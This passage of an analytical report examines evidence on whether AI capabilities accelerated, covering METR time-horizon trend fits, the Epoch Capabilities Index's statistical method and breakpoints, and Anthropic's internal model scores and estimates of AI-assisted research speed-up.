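where n is the number of points, RSS is the sum of the squared distances between the points and the line, and k is the number of parameters. The fit with the lowest AIC wins. If the two lines have to meet, the break adds a second slope and a date, so it must lower the first term by more than 4 to justify itself. In the post, the broken line beat both a straight line and a smooth curve.

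Epoch AI publishes the time horizons it used, and 15 of the models in its table set a record when they came out. A broken line fitted to these 15 points reproduces Epoch's result, with a break in October 2024 and growth about 1.4 times as fast afterward. Its squared error is 46% lower than a straight line's. This lowers the first term of the AIC by about 9, while the extra parameters add a penalty of 4, so the AIC favors the broken line. With so few points, however, statisticians usually apply a correction that raises the penalty to about 8.5, which leaves the broken line barely ahead.

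The October date also depends on two models from 2019 and 2020. Without them, the best-fitting break in the same data is around April 2024, though August fits almost as well and October isn't much worse. The growth rate after the break hardly changes, but the rate before it is then based on just two versions of GPT-4, and the estimated speed-up rises from 1.4 times to 2.5 times.

No model in the table set a record between November 6, 2023, and June 20, 2024, so dating the break to those months means estimating where two trend lines cross in a gap between observations. The choice of task set also affects the apparent acceleration. Version 1.1 lowered the estimates for GPT-4, which makes the growth that followed look steeper, and raised the growth rate for models since 2023 by 26%, more than half the size of the acceleration that Epoch AI found. The spring and autumn dates are therefore compatible,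 and this series can place the break only some time in 2024.

A Bayesian analysis by Korenblit reaches a similar result. It estimates that the break came in early 2024 and that the slope was more than seven times as steep afterward. However, the broken line gets only 64% of the weight when compared with a straight line. Korenblit calls this a lean because the two fit almost equally well.

The change may also have been gradual. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) estimated a doubling time of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt had thought that larger training runs might cause a sudden jump, to a horizon of eight hours by then, but he saw no very large jumps. Moss fitted several smooth curves to METR's data and found that they fit almost equally well, although their forecasts differ greatly. The evidence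 that growth became faster is much stronger than the evidence for any particular breakpoint.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

To fit its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an agent by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption by replacing log₂ t in the formula with a flexible function f(log₂ t), which can rise at different speeds but is the same for all 26 AI systems in their data. The fitted function is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. An agent that can do three-minute tasks therefore needs only a small gain in ability to do most 30-minute tasks. Going from 30 minutes to five hours, also a tenfold increase, takes a much larger gain.

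The new version predicted success on held-out tasks better than the straight-line version on all 12 of Nguyen and Fithian's measures. Much of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. Some of the new estimates for these systems fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. These systems determine the growth rate before the break, so the objection concerns the weakest part of the series.

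The timing also fits. In Epoch AI's table, the record horizon was 8.6 minutes at the end of 2023. It reached 19 minutes with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, 30 minutes with its October version, and 39 minutes with OpenAI's o1 in December. So leading models spent most of 2024 in the flat stretch, where horizons can grow quickly without much improvement in ability.

A flat stretch would cause a level shift, though, rather than a lasting change in slope. Horizons would rise quickly through the stretch and then return to their earlier growth rate. Instead, the record horizons in Epoch AI's table doubled about every 239 days from the first GPT-4 to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then about every 121 days up to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Almost all of that later growth was above 30 minutes.

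On version 1.1, horizons doubled every 117 days between GPT-4's November 2023 version and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and every 113 days from then to Claude Opus 4.5. The flat stretch could account for some of the rapid growth in 2024, but it can't explain why growth was just as fast in 2025, so it probably explains little of the lasting acceleration. It may have made the acceleration appear to begin earlier than it did, because part of the rise in 2024 required little new ability.

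Nguyen and Fithian's estimates of ability, the α in their formula, provide another check because they don't require conversion into human time. After rescaling, they almost coincide with METR's published horizons, with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be a perfect match), so the published horizons already behave much like a measure of ability. METR's straight-line method uses each agent's results on every task, so a flat stretch in one range distorts it only slightly. The close match doesn't prove that ability has the same bend, since a straight line through Epoch AI's 15 records also has a high R², 0.989. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

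The choice of an S-shaped curve for individual agents matters less. In a comment on *How to game the METR plot*, a METR employee showed a quick fit with a different curve and wrote that many such curves lead to the same exponential trend.

### Errors in the human timings

If every task took people twice as long as METR recorded, every horizon would double and the growth rate would stay the same. Errors in the recorded times affect the growth rate only if their relative size varies with task length. If the recorded times were right for short tasks but half the true value for tasks of eight hours or more, the newest models' horizons would have doubled one more time than the graph shows.

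*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how several kinds of timing error affect METR's results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves changed more. Including failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised them by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people raised or lowered them by a factor of 2.3.

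ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had more skilled people attempt the harder tasks, because the necessary data aren't public. If it did, the measured times for those tasks would be too short, and the true growth would be faster than METR's estimate. Only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in version 1.1 have measured human times, and METR estimated the rest. Errors in those estimates could bias the growth rate in either direction. If METR overestimated the times, the recent growth rate is too high.

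The choice of people timed on the tasks affects the level of the horizon even more. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes METR's requirements for them: a degree from one of the top 100 universities or more than three years of relevant experience, plus a qualification task. Such people know the field but not the project. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on tasks from METR's own software. An agent with a one-hour horizon by METR's measure might therefore save a maintainer only a few minutes.

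### Saturation and the longer tasks of November 2026

By late 2025 the best agents could do most of METR's tasks, so their horizons depended on very few tasks. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 (2025) counted only 14 in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time. Succeeding at one or two more of these could noticeably lengthen an agent's horizon, and a developer could achieve this by training the agent on similar machine learning and cybersecurity problems. METR acknowledges in its *February 2026 progress report* that most of the tasks used in the original calculation took people eight hours or less.

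METR's first task set gave Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 289 minutes, with a wide interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes. With the additional long tasks in version 1.1, the estimate was 320 minutes and the interval narrowed to 170 to 729 minutes.

Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the estimate literally. The lower end equals the estimate for Opus 4.5 and the upper end is more than 12 times as long, so the interval, taken at face value, is compatible with anything from no progress to three and a half doublings in ten weeks.

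A paired comparison on the tasks both models attempted would be more precise than comparing these intervals. Still, a task set this close to saturation is poorly suited to detecting a step change between two consecutive models.

The individual results are more informative about reliability than the 12-hour figure. Of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably, according to Cotra. Its capability on these tasks was therefore 74% and its reliability 21%. Agents usually get the same result on every run of a METR task, but Opus 4.6 was inconsistent on ten of these 19, so one successful run on any of those ten was weak evidence that the next would succeed.

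METR addressed the shortage of long tasks in November 2026 with new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original set, and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

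A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, almost the same as the 109 days that METR had found on its first set of tasks for models since 2024. It is longer than the 89 days on version 1.1, but this doesn't show that progress slowed, because a change of tasks had already moved the estimate by 20 days. The update shows no sign of a return to the old doubling time of seven months, which would be a much larger difference. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post about version 1.1, had predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, because developers would by then be using a large share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

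Nguyen and Fithian found a nearly straight relationship between human time and difficulty from 30 minutes up to about a day, but see no reason why it must continue. If difficulty hardly rises between one day and one week, horizons could pass through that range quickly without much gain in ability. If it rises steeply, horizon growth would appear to stall. Repeating their fit on the new, longer tasks could show which is happening.

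METR's growth rates also apply mainly to work that a program can check. METR scored its earlier tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources or a changing environment. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the average task had 3.2 of them and none had more than eight. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. For the November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful.

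## The Epoch Capabilities Index: testing for an acceleration in 2024

METR's series comes from one collection of mostly software tasks, so its acceleration could be specific to those tasks. To build the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI combines each model's results on many, much more varied benchmarks into a single score. The record score also began to rise faster in 2024.

Because it combines average scores, the index measures capability and not reliability.

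### How many benchmarks become one scale

A benchmark can distinguish between models only within a narrow range of ability. Weaker models all score near 0% and stronger ones near 100%, and leading models often pass through that range within a year or two. To track progress for longer, Epoch AI puts benchmarks on a common scale by using models tested on several of them. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index includes 41 benchmarks.

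The method comes from item response theory, which statisticians developed for educational tests. It assumes that

expected score = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's capability, b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. The function σ is the S-shaped logistic curve that METR also uses. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

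Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21, so a model with a capability of 150 should score σ(0.08 × 4.6) = 59% on WeirdML and σ(0.21 × 4.6) = 72% on ARC-AGI. The reverse calculation gives a capability of about 150 both for a model that scores 59% on WeirdML and for another that scores 72% on ARC-AGI, even if the two models have no benchmark in common.

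The method estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together because none of them are known in advance. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) chose the values that brought predicted scores closest to the actual ones, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI has since adopted a Bayesian version, which gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty according to Barry (2026) in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. Neither version uses release dates, so neither builds in a trend over time.

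The formula gives the same predictions if every capability and difficulty rises by ten points, or if the scale stretches and the slopes shrink to match. Epoch AI therefore fixes two scores by convention, 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5. The other scores can change when new results arrive. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, while *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives it 166. Two points are about seven weeks of progress at the recent rate, so scores from different editions of the index shouldn't go into one series.

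A single number also hides differences between kinds of work. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Claude Fable 5.1 overall but lower on software engineering (164 to 167). Scaffolds also affect the scores, and Ho and colleagues took many results from outside sources that don't test every model with the same one. Where a model had several results under different settings, they used the highest.

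### A break in April 2024

Epoch AI's first analysis covered 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, of which 17 set a record on release. For each of 5,000 possible break dates, Epoch AI fitted two lines that met at that date. The lines fit best with a break on April 8, 2024. The record score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, or 1.85 times as fast.

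The broken line lowered the AIC, the penalized measure of fit from the previous section, from 48.8 to 43.6. The small-sample correction mentioned there would reduce this advantage from 5.2 to about 1.6. Epoch AI also used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty of ln(n) for each parameter instead of 2. With 17 points, that penalty is 2.8, and the BIC fell from 50.4 to 47.0. When Epoch AI resampled the records 2,000 times, the broken line had the lower BIC in about 80% of the samples. The 90% intervals were 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date.

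The earlier rate of 8 points a year is less certain than the later rate. Only six of the 17 records came before the break, and four of those date from December 2021 to March 2022, when few benchmarks connect the models. The score of Gopher, the oldest of them, has an interval from 82 to 110. In Epoch AI's table, the record climbed from 104 with Gopher to 126 with GPT-4 in March 2023, or about 17 points a year, then rose by less than one point in the next 11 months. The 8-point rate averages these two periods, so the same records could also reflect a pause in 2023 followed by a return to the pace before it. Epoch AI found that leaving out the models from before 2023 did not substantially change its conclusions, but the earlier rate then depends on even fewer records.

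### Eight curves, judged by their predictions

The first analysis compared a broken line only with a straight one, so it could not rule out a smooth acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested more trend shapes on four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, a mathematics index, and an index from WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems. Epoch AI built the mathematics index with the formula above, but treated each question as a separate test.

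In the table, t is time and the other letters are constants that the fit chooses.

| Curve | Formula | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | p + qt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One straight line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Constant within each group, with a possible jump between them |
| Broken line | A straight line with at most one bend | Changes once, or never |
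| Log-augmented line | p + t(q + r ln t) | Rises slowly |
| Quadratic | p + qt + rt² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | p + q(t + s)^r, with r above 1 | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | p + qe^(rt) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | p + q/(T − t) | Becomes infinite at date T |

A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. The BIC determined whether the data justified a broken line instead of a straight one.

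Flexible curves usually fit past data better than simple ones, so Epoch AI ranked all eight by how well they predicted data not used to fit them. For the ECI, it used expanding-window validation. It fitted each curve to the results up to June 2024 and predicted the later ones, then added the next observation and repeated the process to the end of the series. It measured error by root mean square, in which one miss of six points counts as much as four misses of three points. Epoch AI decided beforehand to rank the curves by their errors over the following six months, and also calculated errors for the next release and for three, nine and twelve months.

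### Faster releases can look like faster progress

Suppose developers' best internal models improve by one point a month, and the developers release a new one every 12 months. The best public model is then 12 points behind just before each release, and about six points behind on average. If the developers switch to monthly releases, the average gap shrinks to half a point. The public record therefore gains an extra five or six points during the switch, although the underlying rate of progress has not changed.

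Record-setting releases did become more frequent. In the ECI table that Epoch AI published in September 2026, a new record came every 110 days on average between GPT-4 and o1-mini, and every 53 days among the reasoning models from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

Epoch AI guarded against this by preparing each series in four ways:

- only models that set a record on release
- the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record
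- the best score available on each day, which stays flat between records
- a daily series that draws a straight line from each record to the next

In the example, the last version rises by 12 points a year both before and after the switch. For the two series based on releases, Epoch AI also calculated the prediction errors day by day, so that a burst of releases would not dominate the average. It reached the same main conclusions with all four versions. Interpolation removes the false steps between releases, but not every effect of changing delays, because it cannot show what developers had in their laboratories.

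Epoch AI then checked how much each ranking depended on individual observations. It ranked the curves again after leaving out one release at a time or, for a daily series, one block containing a tenth of the days. Any curve that outranked the original top curve in at least 5% of these trials was added to a set of best-performing curves. In a series of 20 releases or fewer, a curve has to do this in only one trial to be added. Epoch AI presents this as an approximate check, not a formal statistical test.

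### Acceleration on three metrics, but not on WeirdML

Fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well on each individual metric, so the test is better evidence against a constant rate of progress than for any particular growth rate.

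Holding back later data stops them from affecting how a curve is fitted, but hindsight can still affect which curves are tested. Epoch AI chose the candidates in 2026, when everyone knew which change to look for. In June 2024, no outside forecaster could have fitted a separate line for reasoning models, because developers hadn't released any. The split's success in this comparison therefore doesn't mean that a forecaster could have used it to predict the acceleration.

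A single straight line gave the best predictions on WeirdML V2. Epoch AI offers two possible explanations. The first is that models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent training on work under such limits. The second is that the series may be too short to show a break, since it includes only about a year of results from before reasoning models. If the first explanation is right, the acceleration covers a narrower range of tasks than the word "capabilities" suggests. The three metrics that accelerated lean toward programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and developers can easily reward a model for correct answers.

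### Why the cause remains open

In its September 2026 update, Epoch AI put the trend at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models. On September 12, 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, the fitted line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the line for non-reasoning models was at 132.6. The level shift was therefore about 4.7 points, or nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate. By June 2026, the reasoning line was about 18 points above where the non-reasoning trend would have put it, and the steeper slope accounted for more than 13 of those points.

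This jump may also explain why the first analysis dated the break to April 2024, five months before any reasoning model was available. That analysis required its two lines to meet. The September 2026 lines, extended backward, cross in early February 2024. A jump in September can therefore make the estimated date of a bend months too early, which might lead an analyst to look for causes in the spring of 2024 by mistake.

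Reasoning models combined several changes that developers made within a few months. Developers began training models to produce reasoning tokens, the text in which a model works through a problem. They also used much more reinforcement learning and spent more computing power on each answer. Epoch AI says that splitting models into reasoning and non-reasoning groups cannot separate the effects of these changes. In its September update, Epoch AI also simplified the labels by counting every model released after GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as a reasoning model. Any other improvement in training or data since then would therefore also steepen the reasoning line.

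Two models in the same table give a cleaner comparison. On July 25, 2025, Alibaba released two versions of Qwen3-235B, one that reasons at length and one that answers directly. The reasoning version scored 144.8 and the other scored 139.0, and their 90% intervals do not overlap. The gap of nearly six points is close to the estimated jump, which supports the idea that reasoning caused a level shift. The comparison doesn't explain the steeper slope, and it can't isolate the effect of reasoning tokens, because the two versions also differ in their training and in the computing power they use for each answer. To separate the causes, a developer could let one fixed model reason at different lengths, then repeat the test on versions trained with more or less reinforcement learning.

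The acceleration was also uneven between companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2026) argues that the 2024 break was specific to OpenAI, and that OpenAI held the record so often afterward that its trend became the industry's. Epoch AI's scores fit this account. OpenAI's best score rose by about two points a year from GPT-4 to the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, jumped by more than seven points with o1-mini, and then rose by about 15 points a year up to GPT-5.

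Anthropic's best score also rose by more than seven points when it released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. Over the next seven months, up to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the score rose at only about nine points a year. These rates depend on a few uncertain scores, but they suggest that a developer's best score could jump without immediately starting to follow the faster trend.

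### How soon an acceleration would show

Ho and colleagues also tested how quickly their method could detect a future acceleration. They simulated models whose capability grew steadily until a chosen date and then grew two, four or eight times as fast. They gave each model scores on a random quarter of the simulated benchmarks, used their method to estimate capabilities from those scores, and fitted a line with one break to the estimates. They counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the break exceeded the slope before it by a set ratio.

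With a moderate amount of noise, the method detected a doubling of the rate within two to three months. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. The size of the acceleration made little difference. Epoch AI describes the method as a possible early warning of rapid progress, but notes that a real acceleration might be more gradual than a single break.

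The method also raises many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. If an acceleration began in 10 of 100 periods and the method detected all 10, it would also raise a false alarm in about 34 of the other 90, so fewer than one alarm in four would be real. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using it to decide what to investigate further, not as proof.

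On the real data, the same procedure found a break in April 2024 and a speed-up of 1.95 times. This was just below the threshold of two, so the method would not have reported the 2024 acceleration. When Ho and colleagues added the sparse results from before 2023, the speed-up fell to about 1.7 times and the break moved to mid-2024. A lower threshold would have detected the acceleration but also raised more false alarms. The index alone is therefore a weak tool for a developer or regulator who wants to react within weeks.

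### Whether the points are equal

These comparisons of slopes assume that a point represents the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. Epoch AI states this assumption explicitly, saying that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Psychologists have long disputed whether tests of human ability have equal units, and the same doubt applies to this index. Benchmark scores can show that one model is better than another, but the size of the gap depends on the curve that converts scores into capability.

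A rise from 80% to 90% on a benchmark counts for twice as much capability as a rise from 50% to 60% on the S-shaped curve, but for the same amount on a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. Ho and colleagues tried both shapes, and both predicted held-out scores about equally well, so the data don't show which scale is right.

The choice of scale affects whether progress appears to accelerate. METR's time horizons curve steeply upward when plotted in minutes but follow a nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale. Similarly, if every ECI point above about 130 counted for half as much, the record score would have risen by roughly 8 points a year throughout, with no acceleration in 2024.

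The choice of benchmarks could also distort the scale. More than half of the benchmarks that Ho and colleagues list came out after April 8, 2024, the estimated date of the break, and many of them test mathematics, programming or multi-step reasoning. Developers were training reasoning models in the same skills. If benchmark designers shifted toward what the new models did best, some of that shift would appear in the index as a gain in general capability.

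Two checks by Ho and colleagues reduce this worry but don't remove it. They dropped random sets of benchmarks 100 times, and the overall rate of progress stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 of their original units a year, compared with a main estimate of 0.55. They also found that models scored 0.12 units higher on benchmarks whose results leading developers publish than on other benchmarks. That difference equals less than three months of progress and could be due to chance. Neither check tests whether the 2024 change in rate would still appear with a different mix of benchmarks.

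The objection weakens the evidence for a faster trend more than the evidence for a jump. No non-reasoning model in Epoch AI's table surpassed o1-mini's score until GPT-4.5, five and a half months later. That lead depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching or compressing the scale would not change it. The intervals around the two scores overlap, however, so the length of the lead is uncertain. The slopes do depend on the scale. Record scores run from 126 to 138 for non-reasoning models and from 137 to 162 for reasoning models, so the claim that reasoning models improved more than twice as fast compares different parts of the scale.

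Time horizons offer a partial answer because they are measured in human working time, a unit that comes from outside the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues found a roughly linear relationship between their capability scores and the logarithm of METR's horizons, with an R² of 0.85. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon. At that rate, a gain of 14 points a year would double the horizon about every four months, which is close to METR's recent estimate. But METR's estimates depend on the same kind of curve and on similar tasks, so both series could be distorted in the same way.

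Tests of actual work avoid the problem of units because an employer can judge the result directly. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met Epoch AI's standard for its employees.

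## Anthropic's models since October 2025: one jump or a faster trend

This case concerns capability, not reliability, but it shows how later data can distinguish a one-time jump from a faster trend. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored well above the trend of the company's earlier models. The scores available then were not enough to tell whether progress would return to its old rate. Models that Anthropic built over the following months, some of which it never released, suggest that the rate had risen. It is uncertain how much the rate rose, and even less certain why.

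### One model above the trend

Anthropic measures its models with its own version of the ECI, which it introduced in the system card for Mythos Preview, the technical document released with the model. This version applies Epoch AI's method to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores aren't comparable with Epoch AI's. To look for an acceleration, Anthropic took the models that had set a company record, fitted one line to the earlier ones and another to the later ones, and divided the second slope by the first. It tried a break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the slopes behind the 1.86 ratio as 15.5 points a year before a break at Claude Opus 4.5 and 28.8 after it.

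A single high score at the end of the series would produce a range like this. Anthropic later put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the trend line for its earlier models, a line that rose by 13.6 points a year. Those 5.8 points add about 15 points a year if they are spread over the four and a half months since Opus 4.5, making the slope 2.1 times as steep. If they are spread over the two months since Opus 4.6, they add about 35 points a year and make it 3.6 times as steep. One jump can therefore look like a moderate or a very large change in slope, depending on where the analyst puts the break.

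Anthropic checked the result by leaving out groups of benchmarks and models. It also refitted the index at each earlier release date, using only the data available at the time, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it came out. Anthropic was most uncertain about the choice of benchmarks. Few were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview well, so the model's error bars were large.

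Anthropic wrote that its trajectory had bent upward and that it didn't know whether this would continue with future models. Its later reports fit a single jump better than a faster trend. Claude Opus 4.7 was only about one point above the old line, and the next version, Opus 4.8, did not advance Anthropic's frontier beyond Mythos Preview. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's August 2026 report showed the Opus models on the old line and Mythos several months ahead of it.

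Outside observers had already suggested causes for a one-off jump. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered a fluke, a company catching up after lagging on the index, and an unusually large increase in training compute (the computing power used to train a model). Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested it was about five times larger. A developer can't repeat an increase of that size with every model, so the extra capability would have arrived early without making later progress faster.

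### What the later models added

The Opus models were a weak test of this idea because they may have been much smaller than Mythos, in which case they could fall short of its record even if Anthropic was improving models of every size faster than before. Still, Opus 4.7 was not well above the old trend line, as it should have been if all of Anthropic's models had followed a faster trend since October 2025.

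The August report also covered an internal model that Anthropic calls Model 2. It scored only 1.5 points higher on the index than Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz counts that gain as about a month of progress. The difference was larger on CoBench, an internal test in which models find the root causes of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. The small gain on the index isn't good evidence of a slowdown. In the LessWrong series *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) notes that Model 2 has the same date as a public model on METR's graph, and infers that the two are versions of one underlying model.

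METR then added newer internal models to the series. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and interviews with researchers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR could date an unreleased model by the day most Anthropic employees gained access to it. The comparison is fair only if older models are also dated by internal access. Using their public release dates would make the recent trend look too steep, because staff usually start using a model before its release.

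EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that, with these models, METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that one could argue from the public models alone that there was a jump at Mythos and no other change, but he thinks the internal models rule that out. He also reports that the new models raised the estimate to 1.9 from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card.

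The rise in the fitted ratio favors a slope change over a single jump. If Mythos Preview had been one jump of 5.8 points, later models would have returned to the old rate of progress, and the ratio would have drifted down to around 1.5 about a year after the break. The rise doesn't prove a slope change, because the difference between 1.5 and 1.9 is small compared with the uncertainty in either number.

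A level shift and a slope change can also happen together. dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's graph with other trend lines. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also matched the points well. Starting the steeper slope ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to allow time for the model to affect Anthropic's research, made it 1.69 times as steep. The Opus models were also catching up. They had been rising by about 35 points a year, and Opus 5.5 was close to the Mythos line. dprkay suggests that Anthropic could now train the Opus models on the outputs of the larger Mythos models, which would produce a temporary burst of progress.

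### Why the estimate depends on the analysis

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. The table lists these estimates beside dprkay's fits.

| Analysis | Later slope ÷ earlier slope |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate, Anthropic's models | 1.9 |
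| Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| Jump at Mythos Preview and a new slope | 1.63 |
| The same jump, with the new slope ten weeks later | 1.69 |

The ratio of the recent rate to the earlier one is sensitive to errors in the earlier rate, which is the smaller of the two. On METR's graph, the recent trend is about 29 points a year, so a ratio of 1.9 implies an earlier rate of about 15. The ratio would be 1.6 if the earlier rate were 18, and 2.4 if it were 12. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's warning that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent acceleration look larger than it was.

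As with Epoch AI's index, the result depends on which benchmarks are included. METR cautioned that the acceleration may apply only to well-specified tasks that a program or another model can grade. Progress on messier work might not have sped up as much.

The break date also matters. METR compares progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, so its break comes shortly before the release of Opus 4.5 and about six months before Mythos Preview. METR therefore has more models after the break than Anthropic had in the spring. If METR chose the date because the line seems to bend there, any interval around the estimate should also reflect uncertainty about the date. Mowshowitz reports METR's overall range for the acceleration as about 1.3 to 3.

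The figure for all developers may be lower because companies sped up at different times. nostalgebraist, who attributed the 2024 break to OpenAI, argues that Anthropic had a separate break in late 2025 and that Epoch AI's public index shows it. So the industry as a whole was already progressing quickly during much of METR's comparison period. Adding other developers' models would raise the earlier slope and lower the ratio, even if Anthropic's rate of progress had doubled.

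### Compute, people and AI assistance

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI itself doubles the pace of AI progress. The first check is whether progress has accelerated at all, because if it hasn't, AI assistance can't have caused any acceleration. If progress has accelerated, the cause still needs to be investigated.

METR, which had Anthropic's internal figures, is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Compute was already growing, so it could explain a steeper trend only if its growth had sped up. METR's finding therefore rules out compute as the cause of a steeper trend, but may not rule it out as the cause of a jump. dprkay, who first took METR's statement to rule out both, notes that Mythos Preview was so much better than Opus 4.7 that a jump is hard to dismiss. Mythos Preview may have used as much compute as the earlier trend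 would predict, while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 used less.

METR also interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed staffing data and staff surveys. According to dprkay, two of the 11 researchers METR quotes pointed to hiring, one as the main cause and the other as one of the top two. Another researcher favored a cause unrelated to AI, which Anthropic redacted. Researchers also described "signs of life" suggesting that AI might soon contribute on its own to the most important parts of training, though it could not yet do so to a highly significant degree.

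Staff surveys are hard to convert into a rate of progress. Technical staff who used Mythos Preview estimated, on average, that it made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions what that means. Taken literally, the estimate implies that Anthropic would gain as much from having the model as from having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour without it.

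Anthropic thought a fourfold gain in productivity would less than double the pace of progress, partly because researchers still need compute to test their ideas at scale. It estimated that doubling the pace would take a gain roughly ten times as large, or about 40-fold. Suppose the pace of progress rises as a power e of productivity. Then 40^e = 2, so e is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds up progress by a factor of 4^0.19, or about 1.3. If e were 0.5, the same gain would double the pace. The conclusion depends on which exponent is right, and the survey can't show that.

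Records of code raise the same problem. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that if each line is as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree. If progress scales with output to the power of 0.19, doubling output would speed up progress by only 14%.

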